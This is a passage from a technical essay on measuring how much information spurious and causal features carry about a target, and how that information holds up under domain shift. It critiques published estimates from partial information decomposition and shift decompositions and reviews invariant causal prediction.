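Paul Williams and Randall Beer, who introduced the decomposition in 2010, defined redundancy differently. For each value of the target, they take the smaller of the amounts of information that the two features provide about that value, then average over the target's values. This gives the same figures as Bertschinger's definition in the hospital example, but odd results elsewhere. When the target is the full record of two independent coin tosses and each feature is one of the tosses, the Williams–Beer measure gives 1 bit of redundancy, even though the features have nothing in common. Bertschinger's definition instead assigns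 1 unique bit to each feature.

*Decomposing and Tracing Mutual Information by Quantifying Reachable Decision Regions* (Mages and Rohner, 2023) describes how criticism of the original measure led to several alternatives, and adds another. The collection *Information Decomposition of Target Effects from MultiSource Interactions* reprints two more, by Robin Ince (2017) and by Conor Finn and Joseph Lizier (2018), which calculate the overlap separately for each combination of outcomes. A figure for unique or redundant information therefore means little unless its definition is named. The chain-rule terms don't depend on this choice of definition, and they are enough to show how much information a model would lose in the training domain by dropping a group of features.

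### Birds, cars and their backgrounds

Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formalizing Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, use the decomposition to judge a dataset before anyone trains a model on it. If the spurious feature has a lot of unique information, they expect a model to rely on that feature. A 2024 version measured how spurious a dataset is by this unique information, using Bertschinger's definition.

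That version covers two kinds of image, Waterbirds and Dominoes. In Waterbirds, the target is whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird, and the spurious feature is whether the background is water or land. In Dominoes, the target is whether the lower half of the image shows a car or a truck, and the spurious feature is whether the upper half shows a handwritten 0 or 1. Dominoes has two versions with different group sizes.

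The estimator first splits each image into core object and background. An autoencoder, a network that learns to compress an image and rebuild it, then reduces each part to a short code and sorts the codes into clusters. For Dominoes, each part has ten clusters. The estimator then counts how often each pair of clusters occurs with each label and computes the four parts of the information from these counts.

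Separately, Halder and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and measured its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group with the fewest training images, such as waterbirds on land. When two groups tied for the fewest, they averaged the two accuracies. They repeated this with balanced data, sampling all four combinations of label and background equally often.

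| Dataset | Redundant | Unique to background | Unique to core object | Synergistic | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, unbalanced | 0.006 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.018 | 29.75% |
| Waterbirds, balanced | 0.003 | 0.000 | 0.009 | 0.023 | 86.60% |
| Dominoes 1.0, unbalanced | 0.015 | 0.173 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 90.73% |
| Dominoes 1.0, balanced | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.015 | 91.42% |
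| Dominoes 2.0, unbalanced | 0.029 | 0.562 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 79.79% |
| Dominoes 2.0, balanced | 0.015 | 0.246 | 0.000 | 0.023 | 86.94% |

Balancing lowers the unique information in the background and raises worst-group accuracy in all three datasets. Worst-group accuracy on unbalanced Waterbirds is also low in other work. *Spurious Privacy Leakage in Neural Networks* (2025) reports an average accuracy of 81.08% after ordinary training, but 34.41% in one of the groups where bird and background do not match.

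Halder and colleagues also mixed a land and a water background in each training image. Putting half of one next to half of the other raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds to 92.99% and reduced the estimated unique information in the background to nearly zero. This is consistent with the proposed measure, but any reasonable measure of the link between background and label would also fall, because balancing and mixing both remove that link.

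The measure fails the harder test of predicting how worst-group accuracy differs between datasets. Waterbirds and Dominoes 1.0 have nearly the same unique information in the background, 0.167 and 0.173 bits, yet worst-group accuracy is 29.75% in one and 90.73% in the other. Dominoes 2.0 has more than three times as much unique information in the background, but its worst-group accuracy is between those two values.

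The table's figure of 0.246 bits for balanced Dominoes 2.0 is also a problem. If all four groups are equally common, the digit is independent of the label, so it carries no information about the label, unique or otherwise.

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land, 184 landbirds on water, 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water. These counts alone determine how many bits the type of background carries about the label, so they provide a direct check on the estimator. The next table compares the result with the estimator's figure for the background (redundant plus unique) in the unbalanced data, and also gives the estimator's figure for the core object.

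| Dataset | Entropy of the label | Background, from group sizes | Background, estimated | Core object, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 0.782 | 0.538 | 0.173 | 0.006 |
| Dominoes 1.0 | 1.000 | 0.189 | 0.188 | 0.015 |
| Dominoes 2.0 | 0.993 | 0.247 | 0.591 | 0.029 |

The estimate is almost exact for Dominoes 1.0, but it is only a third of the background's information in Waterbirds and more than twice what the group sizes allow in Dominoes 2.0. The group sizes in the unbalanced Dominoes 2.0 data give 0.247 bits, close to the puzzling 0.246 in the balanced row. That calculation may have used the unbalanced data, though the match could be a coincidence.

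The estimates for the core object are much too low everywhere. The kind of bird determines the label by construction, so a recognisable bird should carry nearly all of the 0.782 bits, but the estimator finds only 0.006. The classifier's accuracy also shows that the estimates miss information. If the classifier is right at least 86.6% of the time in every group of the balanced Waterbirds data, the images must carry at least 0.43 bits about the label, but the four estimated parts add up to only 0.035.

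This undermines the interpretation of the measure as well as its accuracy. When the core object determines the label, the background can add nothing, so its true unique information is 0 under Bertschinger's definition in both the balanced and unbalanced versions. The estimates are large and positive because the clusters have lost the difference between waterbirds and landbirds, or between cars and trucks. The estimator therefore measures how much more easily one particular compression method picks up the background than the object.

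Such a comparison could still be useful because a classifier may have similar difficulties. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) reports that even a few examples with a simple spurious feature and a complex core feature can make a model rely mainly on the spurious one. Telling waterbirds from landbirds is probably harder than telling cars from trucks, which would help explain why the model does so much worse on Waterbirds.

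A simpler explanation is that the background matches the label in 95% of Waterbirds training images, while the digit matches it in only 75% of Dominoes 1.0 images. The information calculated from group sizes also puts the three datasets in the right order, with 0.189 bits corresponding to 90.73%, 0.247 to 79.79% and 0.538 to 29.75%. Three datasets are too few to establish a rule, but counting labelled backgrounds works better here than the more elaborate estimate.

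In the 2025 version of the work, Halder and colleagues replace unique information with a new measure, which they chose after comparing several candidates on simple examples. They report that it agrees with worst-group accuracy across six datasets. The new measure is still calculated from the four parts, so a better formula would not by itself solve the problem of estimating them.

### Estimating information from limited data

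One can estimate mutual information by counting when there are only a few yes-or-no features, but this soon becomes impossible as features are added. Twenty-five yes-or-no features have about 34 million combinations. The diabetes data contain about 969,000 training respondents, so most combinations would never appear in them.

Sparse counts make features look more informative than they are. Suppose a feature with k equally common values is independent of a yes-or-no target. In a sample of N cases, chance differences still produce an average estimate of about

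(k − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits.

Ten clusters for each half of a Dominoes image make 100 combinations. With 10,000 training images, the formula gives an error of 0.007 bits, which equals the synergy reported for unbalanced Dominoes 1.0, so that synergy could be entirely noise. Merging different images into one cluster causes an error in the opposite direction, because it can only lose information, but the two errors do not reliably cancel.

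A permutation test gives some protection against noise by shuffling the data many times to destroy the relation in question and checking how often chance alone gives as large a value. In *When Does Synergy Help Active Feature Acquisition?*, Li, Bouma and Dhali (2026) looked for synergy between pairs of intensive-care measurements. They reduced each measurement to two values and used the Williams–Beer definition of synergy. The strongest pair, a coma score and the oxygen level in arterial blood, had a synergy of only 0.0127 bits, but none of 2,000 shuffles gave a value as large.

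Li, Bouma and Dhali tested 351 pairs, so they also split the patients into two halves of 6,000. Of the 51 synergistic pairs they found in one half, 36 replicated in the other and 15 did not, even with thousands of patients and only two possible values per measurement. Synergy of about a hundredth of a bit can therefore be real, but some findings of it fail to replicate even under these conditions.

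For continuous features, a common method estimates information from the distances between neighbouring data points. Yang and colleagues explain that this works for a moderate number of dimensions but becomes unreliable in high ones, where it may need very many samples. Neural networks work better in high dimensions, but training a separate network for every conditional term is impractical. Training a single network on all features at once would take less computation, but it can go wrong.

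If two features are identical, the network can predict just as well from one and ignore the other, so its internal summary of the ignored feature may be empty. An estimate based on these summaries would then attribute all the information to one copy and none to the other, treating redundant information as unique. Yang and colleagues avoid this by hiding whole features at random during training, so each summary has to be useful when the others are missing.

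Another option is to train ordinary prediction models and measure their log loss on new cases from the training domain. A model's expected log loss cannot be lower than the conditional entropy of the target given the features, so the target's entropy minus the log loss (the log-loss gain) is a lower bound on the information in the features, apart from sampling error. To estimate what S adds to C, one can train a model on C alone and another on both, then subtract the second model's log loss from the first's.

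The difference between two lower bounds, however, can be higher or lower than the true value. In the hospital example, an ideal model has a log loss of 0.811 bits with C alone and 0.511 bits with both C and S, so the correct estimate for S is 0.300 bits. If the model with C alone is poorly trained and has a loss of 0.850 bits, the estimate for S rises to 0.339 bits. The same error in the model with both groups would make S look less useful than it is. A fair comparison between causal and non-causal groups therefore requires tuning both models with equal care.

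Models are especially likely to miss synergy. Kontras and colleagues trained a network on artificial data in which the target could be predicted from one particular input in some cases, from either input in others, and only from both together in the rest, as with the two coins. The network was right on 94.4% of test cases overall but on only 50.1% of those that needed both inputs, which is no better than guessing. It had memorised the few training cases that needed both inputs without learning the rule. An estimate of synergy based on this network's log loss would wrongly suggest that the data contained none.

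Kontras and colleagues also describe a method that does not require training a separate model for each group. They blank out the useful parts of one group and measure how much the uncertainty about the target rises. If the probabilities are exact, this rise is at most the information about the target that the group adds to the other group. The two are equal only if the blanking removes everything useful that the other group does not also supply.

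### Equal information, different roles

Even perfect estimates would not show which features are core and which are spurious. In *FiLoRA*, a study of how to control which features a model uses, Chung, Han and colleagues (2026) measured the mutual information between groups of features and the label in three datasets. One pairs film posters and plot summaries with genres, and the other two contain recordings of people expressing emotions. Several of the 20 groups with the most information about the label were mostly spurious.

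In one of the emotion datasets, the picture's surface appearance and visual effects were more strongly associated with the label than small facial movements were. In the other, appearance and facial expression were about equally informative. Chung and colleagues also compared how well the labels could be distinguished using only core or only spurious features, and by one of their two measures the difference was marginal. They used annotated tags describing each example, so these results measure how the tags relate to the labels, not all the information in the images and sound.

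Partial information decomposition has the same limitation, because it too uses only the joint distribution. Reversing both arrows in the hospital example, so that they run from scanner to disease and from disease to dust work, gives a graph that can produce the same joint distribution and therefore the same figures. We call the scanner spurious because we know how hospitals use scanners, and that information is not in the patients' records.

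## How much of the information survives on test data

Suppose the hospital with the portable scanner shares its model with a second hospital, which keeps a portable scanner in the screening clinic and sends seriously ill patients to a fixed one. Half the patients there have the lung disease (Y), as before, and dust work (C) still matches disease status for 75% of patients. But use of the portable scanner (S) matches disease status for only 10% of patients, down from 85% at the first hospital.

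These numbers are based on the original version of Colored MNIST, the task with red and green digits, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). The designers flip the label at random for a quarter of the images, so a model that uses only the digit's shape can reach 75% accuracy, as *Fishr* (2021) points out. They then match the colour to the label, except in 20% of the images in one training domain, 10% in the other and 90% in the test domain, according to *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020). The two training domains are equally large, so colour agrees with the label for 85% of the pooled training images. P(Y | X) differs between the domains, as *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) notes, so this is a case of concept shift.

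S carries more information at the second hospital than at the first. A sign that is wrong 90% of the time is as useful as one that is right 90% of the time, provided one knows to reverse it:

I_test(Y; S) = 1 − H(0.1) = 0.531 bits,

up from 0.390 bits. C and S together carry 0.601 bits, up from 0.489. *MCIR* (2026), a method that ranks features by the information they share with a model's output, comes with a warning that the ranking can change when the data do. Here the ranking by information about the disease stays the same, with S first at both hospitals, and yet S ruins the predictions of the model from the first hospital.

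### What a refitted model could extract

A model refitted at the second hospital could learn to reverse S. How much information it could extract depends on the kind of model, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define predictive V-information to take this into account. V is a set of permitted models, such as all logistic regressions. Each model gives probabilities for Y, either after seeing X or without seeing anything (∅). The V-entropy is the lowest expected log loss that the models in the set can reach, and V-information is the reduction in V-entropy from seeing X:

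H_V(Y | X) = inf E[−log₂ f(y | x)], over all f in V
I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X).

Xu and colleagues require that the models in V be able to ignore X, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible model, V-information equals mutual information. For smaller sets, the two can differ greatly. An encrypted message has as much mutual information with the sender's plans as the plain text, but almost no V-information for a reader who cannot break the code. Decrypting the message increases the V-information, whereas no computation can increase mutual information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also uses a conditional version, which measures what one variable adds to another for a given kind of model.

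The second hospital might keep the old two-feature model and refit only a constant and a factor that scales all the effects together, as researchers did with the diabetes scores. The best factor is −0.87, and the V-information for this set of models is 0.22 bits. The factor has to be negative to reverse the effect of S, but it also reverses the effect of C, which did not need reversing. A logistic regression with a separate weight for each feature can reverse the effect of S alone, and it extracts all 0.601 bits.

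### What the trained model delivers

If the second hospital uses the old model unchanged, the relevant measure is the log-loss gain, which is the target's entropy on the test data minus the model's log loss there. Write q_train(y | x) for the model's probabilities and p_test(y | x) for the true ones in the test domain. The expected log loss has two parts:

E_test[−log₂ q_train(y | x)] = E_test[−log₂ p_test(y | x)] + E_test[log₂ (p_test(y | x) / q_train(y | x))].

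The first part is the conditional entropy H_test(Y | X). The second is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) between the true probabilities and the model's, meaning the extra log loss that comes from using the wrong probabilities. It is zero if the model's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Subtracting both parts from H_test(Y) gives

log-loss gain = I_test(Y; X) − E_test[KL(p_test(y | x) ‖ q_train(y | x))].

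The gain can therefore be negative even when the features are highly informative. If V contains both the old model and a model that predicts the correct base rate for everyone, the gain is at most the V-information in the test domain, which is at most the mutual information.

With S as its only feature, the old model assigns 85% probability to whatever S indicates. S is right for 10% of the new patients, where the log loss is 0.234 bits each, and wrong for the other 90%, where it is 2.737 bits each. The average log loss is 2.487 bits, so the gain is 1 − 2.487 = −1.487 bits. The table shows the same calculation for the other models.

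| Features | Information, first hospital | Information, second hospital | Cost of wrong probabilities | Gain, second hospital | Accuracy, second hospital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.189 | 0.189 | 0 | 0.189 | 75% |
| S | 0.390 | 0.531 | 2.018 | −1.487 | 10% |
| C and S | 0.489 | 0.601 | 1.594 | −0.993 | 10% |

The model with both features is as inaccurate as the one with S alone, because it makes the prediction S indicates whenever the two features disagree. Its log loss is lower because it gives those predictions a probability of only 65%.

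*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces Colored MNIST to two yes-or-no features with the same probabilities as C and S, and measures squared error instead of log loss. The model fitted on both features is wrong in 90% of cases in the test domain. Its loss is 0.985, compared with 0.5 for a model that ignores both features and 0.375 for one that uses only shape. In the original Colored MNIST experiments, networks trained in the ordinary way on the images also did worse than chance in the test domain.

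Accuracy can stay the same despite this kind of damage. In another example from Kamath and colleagues, shape agrees with the label for 90% of training images, and colour for 80% in one domain and 75% in the other. The fitted model follows shape whenever shape and colour disagree, so reversing the colour leaves its accuracy at 90%. But its loss rises from about 0.15 to 0.28, because the colour now lowers its confidence in correct predictions and raises it in wrong ones.

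A small negative gain may also come solely from a difference in how common the target is in the training and test domains. The gain compares the model with a baseline that predicts the test domain's rate for everyone, and the model is trained without that rate. In the diabetes survey, a model that ignores every answer and predicts the training rate of 12.7% for everyone has a gain of −0.013 bits among the other racial and ethnic groups, where the rate is 17.4%.

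### How unreliable can S become before it does harm?

A fall from 85% to 10% is extreme. If S agrees with the disease for a share a of the new patients, the gain of the old model with both features is

gain = −1.190 + 1.975a bits,

so each percentage point of agreement is worth about 0.02 bits. This exceeds the 0.189 bits from C alone as long as a is above about 70%. By accuracy, the threshold is 75%, which is the accuracy of C alone.

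When agreement is between 70% and 75%, adding S lowers accuracy but raises the gain. At 72%, for example, accuracy falls from 75% to 72%, while the gain rises from 0.189 to 0.232 bits. The model makes more mistakes, but many of them come when the features conflict and its confidence is low, so they reduce the gain only slightly. Which measure is better depends on whether the hospital acts on the probabilities or just on the yes-or-no answers. By either measure, agreement can fall by at least ten points before the hospital would have been better off without S.

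Some effects of the target are more stable than S. In *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025) construct an example with two training domains and one test domain. A model that uses the target's causes and an unstable feature has an error rate of 1% in the first training domain and 49% in the test domain. A model that uses only the causes has an error rate of 20% in all three domains, and a model that uses only a stable effect of the target has an error rate between 3% and 5% in all three.

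### Attributing the information to kinds of shift

Reddy and colleagues split a model's predictive information, I(Y; Ŷ), where Ŷ is the prediction, into six terms. Write φ for the model's internal summary of the features and E for the name of the domain. The model computes Ŷ from φ, so Ŷ cannot contain anything about Y that φ lacks:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

The last term is the residual, the information that the summary contains but the prediction loses. The next step is to see how much I(φ; Y) changes when one conditions on the domain. This change is the co-information of φ, Y and E, and one can write it in three ways:

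I(φ; Y) − I(φ; Y | E) = I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ) = I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y).

The three are equal because writing any of them out in entropies gives the same symmetric sum, H(φ) + H(Y) + H(E) − H(φ, Y) − H(φ, E) − H(Y, E) + H(φ, Y, E). Averaging the second and third forms gives the decomposition:

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) + ½[I(Y; E) − I(Y; E | φ)] + ½[I(φ; E) − I(φ; E | Y)] − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

| Term | Name | What it measures |
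|---|---|---|
| I(φ; Y \| E) | Conditional informativeness | What the features tell about the target within a domain, on average |
| I(Y; E) | Label shift | How much the target's frequency differs between domains |
| I(Y; E \| φ) | Concept shift | What the domain adds about the target once the features are known |
| I(φ; E) | Feature shift | How much the features differ between domains |
| I(φ; E \| Y) | Variation | How much the features differ between domains among cases with the same target value |
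| I(φ; Y \| Ŷ) | Residual | What the prediction loses |

The formula is correct, but its two brackets are always equal, so feature shift cannot change unless at least one other term changes too. The effect on the prediction depends on which other term changes. Reddy and colleagues warn that making φ independent of the domain, as some fairness methods do, can reduce predictive information because feature shift has a plus sign, but the sign alone does not determine the effect.

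When a model uses only S and the pool has equal numbers of patients from the two hospitals, label shift and feature shift are both zero, because the disease and the use of the portable scanner are each equally common at both hospitals. Conditional informativeness is 0.461 bits, while concept shift and variation are each 0.459 bits. That leaves 0.002 bits, so S is almost useless to a model that doesn't know which hospital a patient is in.

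Predictive information also doesn't account for how wrong a model's probabilities are. Reddy and colleagues acknowledge that a classifier that always gives the wrong answer to a balanced yes-or-no question has 1 bit of predictive information and an accuracy of 0%. At the second hospital, the old model with S alone has 0.531 bits of predictive information and a gain of −1.487 bits. The decomposition can help explain how well the data would allow a model to predict, but not how well an existing model will do.

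### When the shift terms do not cancel

Reddy and colleagues also give a simpler formula for data with a hidden confounder whose distribution differs between domains. If the features all cause the target, or all result from it, then according to their Proposition 4.2 the four shift terms cancel, leaving

I(Y; Ŷ) = I(φ; Y | E) − I(φ; Y | Ŷ).

From this they conclude that a model should learn a separate relation for each domain.

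For features that cause the target, the proof assumes that variation is at least as large as feature shift and that label shift is at least as large as concept shift. By the identity above, the first inequality means that the co-information is zero or negative, and the second means that it is zero or positive. Both can hold only if the co-information is exactly zero, which a hidden confounder does not guarantee. Conditioning on a common effect does open a path between its causes, which is the argument for the first inequality, but when the causes are already associated, conditioning can also remove most of that association.

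The formula fails badly when domain, feature and target almost always match. Suppose there are two equally common domains, and the hidden confounder U is always 0 in one and 1 in the other. The feature X equals U in 99% of cases. When X and U are equal, Y has the same value as them 99% of the time, and when they differ, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1. U then affects both X and Y, and X affects Y, as the proposition requires. X and Y match in 98.5% of cases, so X carries 0.888 bits about Y. Within either domain, almost every case has the same X and the same Y, so the conditional informativeness is only 0.022 bits. For a model that outputs X, the residual is zero, and the proposition gives 0.022 bits when the correct answer is 0.888.

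In the scanner example, where the hospital affects only S, the error is in the opposite direction. The conditional informativeness is 0.461 bits, but the predictive information is 0.002 bits.

The advice to learn separate relations is still sometimes right. In the two-hospital example, knowing which hospital a patient is in adds 0.459 bits to the information S gives about the target. But a model needs data from a domain to learn the relation there, and no one could have learned from the first hospital's records alone that the relation between S and the target would reverse at the second.

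### Shift measurements on eight datasets

Reddy and colleagues measured the four shift terms on the raw features of eight tabular datasets, all with yes-or-no targets. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, gives the concept shift that the identity implies if the other three figures are correct.

| Dataset | Variation | Label shift | Feature shift | Concept shift, reported | Concept shift, implied |
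|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital readmission | 0.107 | 0.068 | 0.097 | 2.032 | 0.078 |
| Food stamps | 0.126 | 0.030 | 0.108 | 2.118 | 0.048 |
| Income | 0.168 | 0.075 | 0.147 | 2.059 | 0.096 |
| Public health coverage | 0.231 | 0.412 | 0.222 | 1.945 | 0.421 |
| Unemployment | 0.117 | 0.019 | 0.114 | 2.010 | 0.022 |
| Diabetes | 0.032 | 0.048 | 0.022 | 2.132 | 0.058 |
| Hypertension | 0.090 | 0.183 | 0.037 | 1.883 | 0.236 |
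| Maths tutor (ASSISTments) | 0.293 | 0.260 | 0.306 | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Seven of the eight reported values for concept shift are impossible because they exceed 1 bit. A yes-or-no target has at most 1 bit of uncertainty, so learning the domain cannot remove more than that. The values would also be too high in nats, which use natural logarithms, because the maximum is then 0.69.

The value for the maths tutor is below the ceiling but inconsistent with the rest of its row. Label shift minus concept shift should equal feature shift minus variation, but the first difference is −0.107 and the second is +0.013.

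The implied values are possible, but any errors in the other columns would carry over to them. For diabetes, one can check label shift directly. If half the sample comes from each group of respondents, base rates of 12.7% and 17.4% give a label shift of 0.003 bits, whereas the reported figure is 0.048 bits. Dividing the second group by race would raise the calculated figure, though probably not by much.

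The choice of estimator probably explains at least some of these errors. The code that Reddy and colleagues published uses the Non-parametric Entropy Estimation Toolbox, which is mainly for continuous variables, but the target, the domain and most survey answers are discrete. The toolbox's documentation refers users with discrete data to another package and warns that the estimators do poorly on strongly related variables. The infovar package, which includes code adapted from the toolbox, uses base-2 logarithms by default and adds tiny random noise to separate tied values. A modified version of the toolbox, npeet plus, adds conditional estimates for discrete and mixed data, which are needed to measure concept shift here.

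Reddy and colleagues report that all the values differ significantly from zero across ten random subsets of the data. This rules out chance differences between subsets, but an estimator with a constant error would pass the same test. For example, the value for hospital readmission is 2.032, which is impossible, yet its standard deviation is 0.000.

They also take the four nonzero shifts as a sign of hidden confounding. Even exact measurements would not establish this, because domains can differ in all four ways without hidden confounding. For example, the target's frequency could change and doctors could also start recording a symptom differently.

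The appendix gives some reason to trust the measurements on trained models more than those on raw features. For the models' internal summaries, label shift is close to concept shift and feature shift is close to variation, so both bracketed differences are near zero. The simplified formula may therefore be a fair approximation on these datasets, although the proof does not establish it.

The slides for *When Shifts Happen*, the 2026 conference version by Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues, present both formulas unchanged and omit the table of shifts. A follow-up, *Boosting for Predictive Sufficiency* (Abbavaram, Verma and colleagues, 2026), argues that boosted trees do well under hidden confounding because they find stable environments within the data.

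Kernel tests can also show whether a shift term is zero, but they do not measure it in bits. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, use a kernel measure of dependence that is zero only when two variables are independent. They apply it directly to feature shift. For variation and concept shift, they first use regression to remove the influence of the conditioning variable, which assumes that the remaining noise is additive.

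A large shift may also be harmless. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on neural networks for tabular data, uses a signal that grows when the features shift, even if the shift doesn't hurt the model. It therefore adds a second signal, the drop in the model's confidence.

### Measuring the gain in practice

Log loss avoids most of these estimation problems because it needs only a model's predicted probabilities and the true outcomes. For this reason, *The Information-Theoretic Imperative* (2025) prefers log loss and regret (the excess loss under shift) to mutual information. A hospital or a bank could compare its feature groups as follows.

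1. Set aside test records in both domains, and a separate batch of labelled records from the new domain for refitting.
2. Fit one model on each feature group, using only the training domain: no features, causal features, arguably causal features and all features. Tune them with equal care. Keep the probabilities away from 0 and 1, because a single outcome that the model called impossible makes the log loss infinite.
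3. For each test record, calculate log₂ q(y | x) − log₂ p(y), where q is the model's probability for the actual outcome and p is that outcome's frequency in the same domain's test records. The average is the log-loss gain. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a similar score for single cases, which is negative when the model would do better to ignore the input.
4. Refit each model on the batch from the new domain and score it on the same test records. Apart from sampling error, this gives a lower bound on the V-information there.
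5. Resample the test records with replacement, say 1,000 times, and recalculate all the gains each time. The spread gives an interval for each gain. Keep each record's scores from all the models together, so that the differences between feature groups get intervals too.

The intervals matter because scores for single cases vary a lot. In the hospital example, a prediction from C alone scores +0.585 bits when it is right and −1 bit when it is wrong. With 1,000 test patients, the 95% interval around the gain of 0.189 bits is about ±0.04 bits, which is too wide to detect a small difference between hospitals. Refitting also needs enough data. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error of V-information estimates. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of the number of records and is larger for more flexible sets of models.

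If the old model's gain is low in the new domain but the refitted model's is high, the relation has changed, and refitting on new data will fix the problem. If both gains are low, either the information is missing or this kind of model cannot extract it. The method from *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) can be used to find which variables are responsible for a drop. It tests whether a shift in a few variables reproduces the change in performance across all subgroups, and it keeps every explanation that the test fails to reject. With few records the test rejects little, so a long list of explanations may only mean that the sample was small.

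Calculating the gain in a new domain requires labels from that domain. Without them, Jalaldoust and colleagues compute an upper bound on the error from training-domain data and a causal graph that marks which mechanisms may differ between domains, so the bound depends on the graph being correct.

The more common substitute is to hold out one of the training domains, but this can mislead, as it does on Colored MNIST. A model fitted on both features in the domain with 90% colour agreement has a gain of 0.345 bits in the domain with 80% agreement. A model fitted in the 80% domain has a gain of 0.556 bits in the 90% domain. Shape alone gives 0.189 bits in each, so both checks favour using colour. In the test domain, however, the pooled model that uses colour has a gain of almost −1 bit.

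## Why causal features are expected to be stable, and when they are not

When we can't tell from the available domains which relations will last, as on Colored MNIST, we need some other reason to trust a feature. Causal theory gives a reason to trust the target's causes, because the target should keep responding to them in the same way when other things change. This argument has four premises.

1. The mechanism that produces the target is the same in every domain. People with the same causes of diabetes run the same risk wherever they live.
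2. The data include all the direct causes of the target.
3. No hidden confounder influences both a feature and the target.
4. Domains differ only by interventions on the features. A new domain may change how much people weigh or smoke, but it doesn't act on diabetes directly.

If all four hold, the predictor that uses the direct causes has the smallest worst-case error over arbitrarily large interventions. Nastl and Hardt give the result, which they credit to Nicolai Meinshausen, as

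θ_causal = argmin_θ sup E_Q[ℓ(Y, f_θ(X))], over all Q in Q(do).

Here f_θ is a predictor with parameters θ, and ℓ is the loss. Q(do) is the set of distributions that can arise from setting every feature to a chosen value. The supremum is the predictor's loss under the worst of these distributions, and the causal parameters minimize it.

The proof for squared error is short. Suppose Y = f(direct causes) + noise, where the noise has variance σ² and is independent of the features. If somebody sets the features to x, the best prediction is f(x), which has an expected error of σ² whatever x is. A predictor g that differs from f at some x has an expected error of σ² + (g(x) − f(x))² at that x, so its worst-case error is larger than σ².

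This does not guarantee a low error in any particular domain. If the causes carry little information about the target, the causal predictor is hardly better than the base rate, but it is still the best by this criterion. The set Q(do) also makes effects of the target useless as predictors. In each of its distributions, somebody has fixed the patient's blood pressure, so it no longer depends on diabetes and carries no information about it.

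In an example from *Invariant Risk Minimization*, a cause X₁ has variance σ², the target Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and an effect X₂ equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The two training domains are equally large, with σ² = 10 in one and σ² = 20 in the other. Least squares on the pooled data predicts Y as 0.0625X₁ + 0.9375X₂, while the causal predictor is X₁. The table compares their expected squared errors.

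| Test domain | X₁ only | X₁ and X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| σ² = 10, as in training | 10 | 0.92 |
| σ² = 20, as in training | 20 | 0.96 |
| σ² = 10, every X₂ is 2 too high | 10 | 4.4 |
| σ² = 10, every X₂ is 5 too high | 10 | 22.9 |
| σ² = 10, somebody sets X₂ to 0 | 10 | 18.8 |
| σ² = 10, somebody sets X₂ to 100 | 10 | about 8,800 |

The causal predictor performs by far the best in the worst case, but dropping X₂ improves predictions only when the error in X₂ exceeds 3.2, more than three times the standard deviation of its noise. Nastl and Hardt likewise found in simulations that causal features did best only after a strong shift. Compromises that reduce the weight on effects instead of dropping them are meant for moderate shifts.

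The first two rows also show that a predictor's error can change even when the relation it uses stays the same. The best coefficient on X₁ is 1 in both domains, but the causal predictor's error doubles because the target has become noisier.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, reverse this argument and use stability to look for causes. If the direct causes keep the same relation to the target in every domain, then searching for relations that stay the same may reveal the causes.

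1. For every subset of the features, including the empty one, regress the target on the subset and test whether the coefficients and the distribution of the errors are the same in all domains.
2. Keep every subset that the test does not reject.
3. Return the features that belong to all of the kept subsets.

Suppose X₁ has variance 1 in domain A and 4 in domain B. The target is X₁ plus noise with variance 1 in both domains. X₂ is the target plus noise with variance 1 in A and 4 in B.

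| Subset | Coefficients in A | Error variance in A | Coefficients in B | Error variance in B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2 | – | 5 | Rejected |
| X₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Kept |
| X₂ | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.56 | 2.22 | Rejected |
| X₁, X₂ | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.8 | Rejected |

With enough data, only the subset with X₁ survives, so the method returns X₁.

Taking the intersection limits how often the method includes a false cause. If the test wrongly rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time, the set of true causes passes at least 95% of the time. Whenever it passes, the intersection can contain only true causes. The method therefore includes a false cause at most 5% of the time, but it may miss any number of true ones. With a single domain it returns nothing, because every relation is trivially the same in all domains and so the empty subset passes.

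Peters and colleagues illustrate the test with data from gene-knockout experiments. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varies more in the experiments than in ordinary observations, so the empty subset fails. The difference is no longer significant given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, so the subset containing only that gene passes. The method then returns YPL273W if every subset that passes includes it, and nothing otherwise.

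For linear models with normally distributed noise, Peters and colleagues prove that the method can identify all the direct causes if each feature is the only one intervened on in some domain. Few collections of hospitals or states come close to meeting this condition. The search is also slow, because each extra feature doubles the number of subsets. It can stop early if the empty subset passes or if two of the kept subsets share no features, because the answer is then empty. Otherwise, one can limit the size of the subsets or first discard features that seem useless for prediction, though this weakens the guarantee somewhat.

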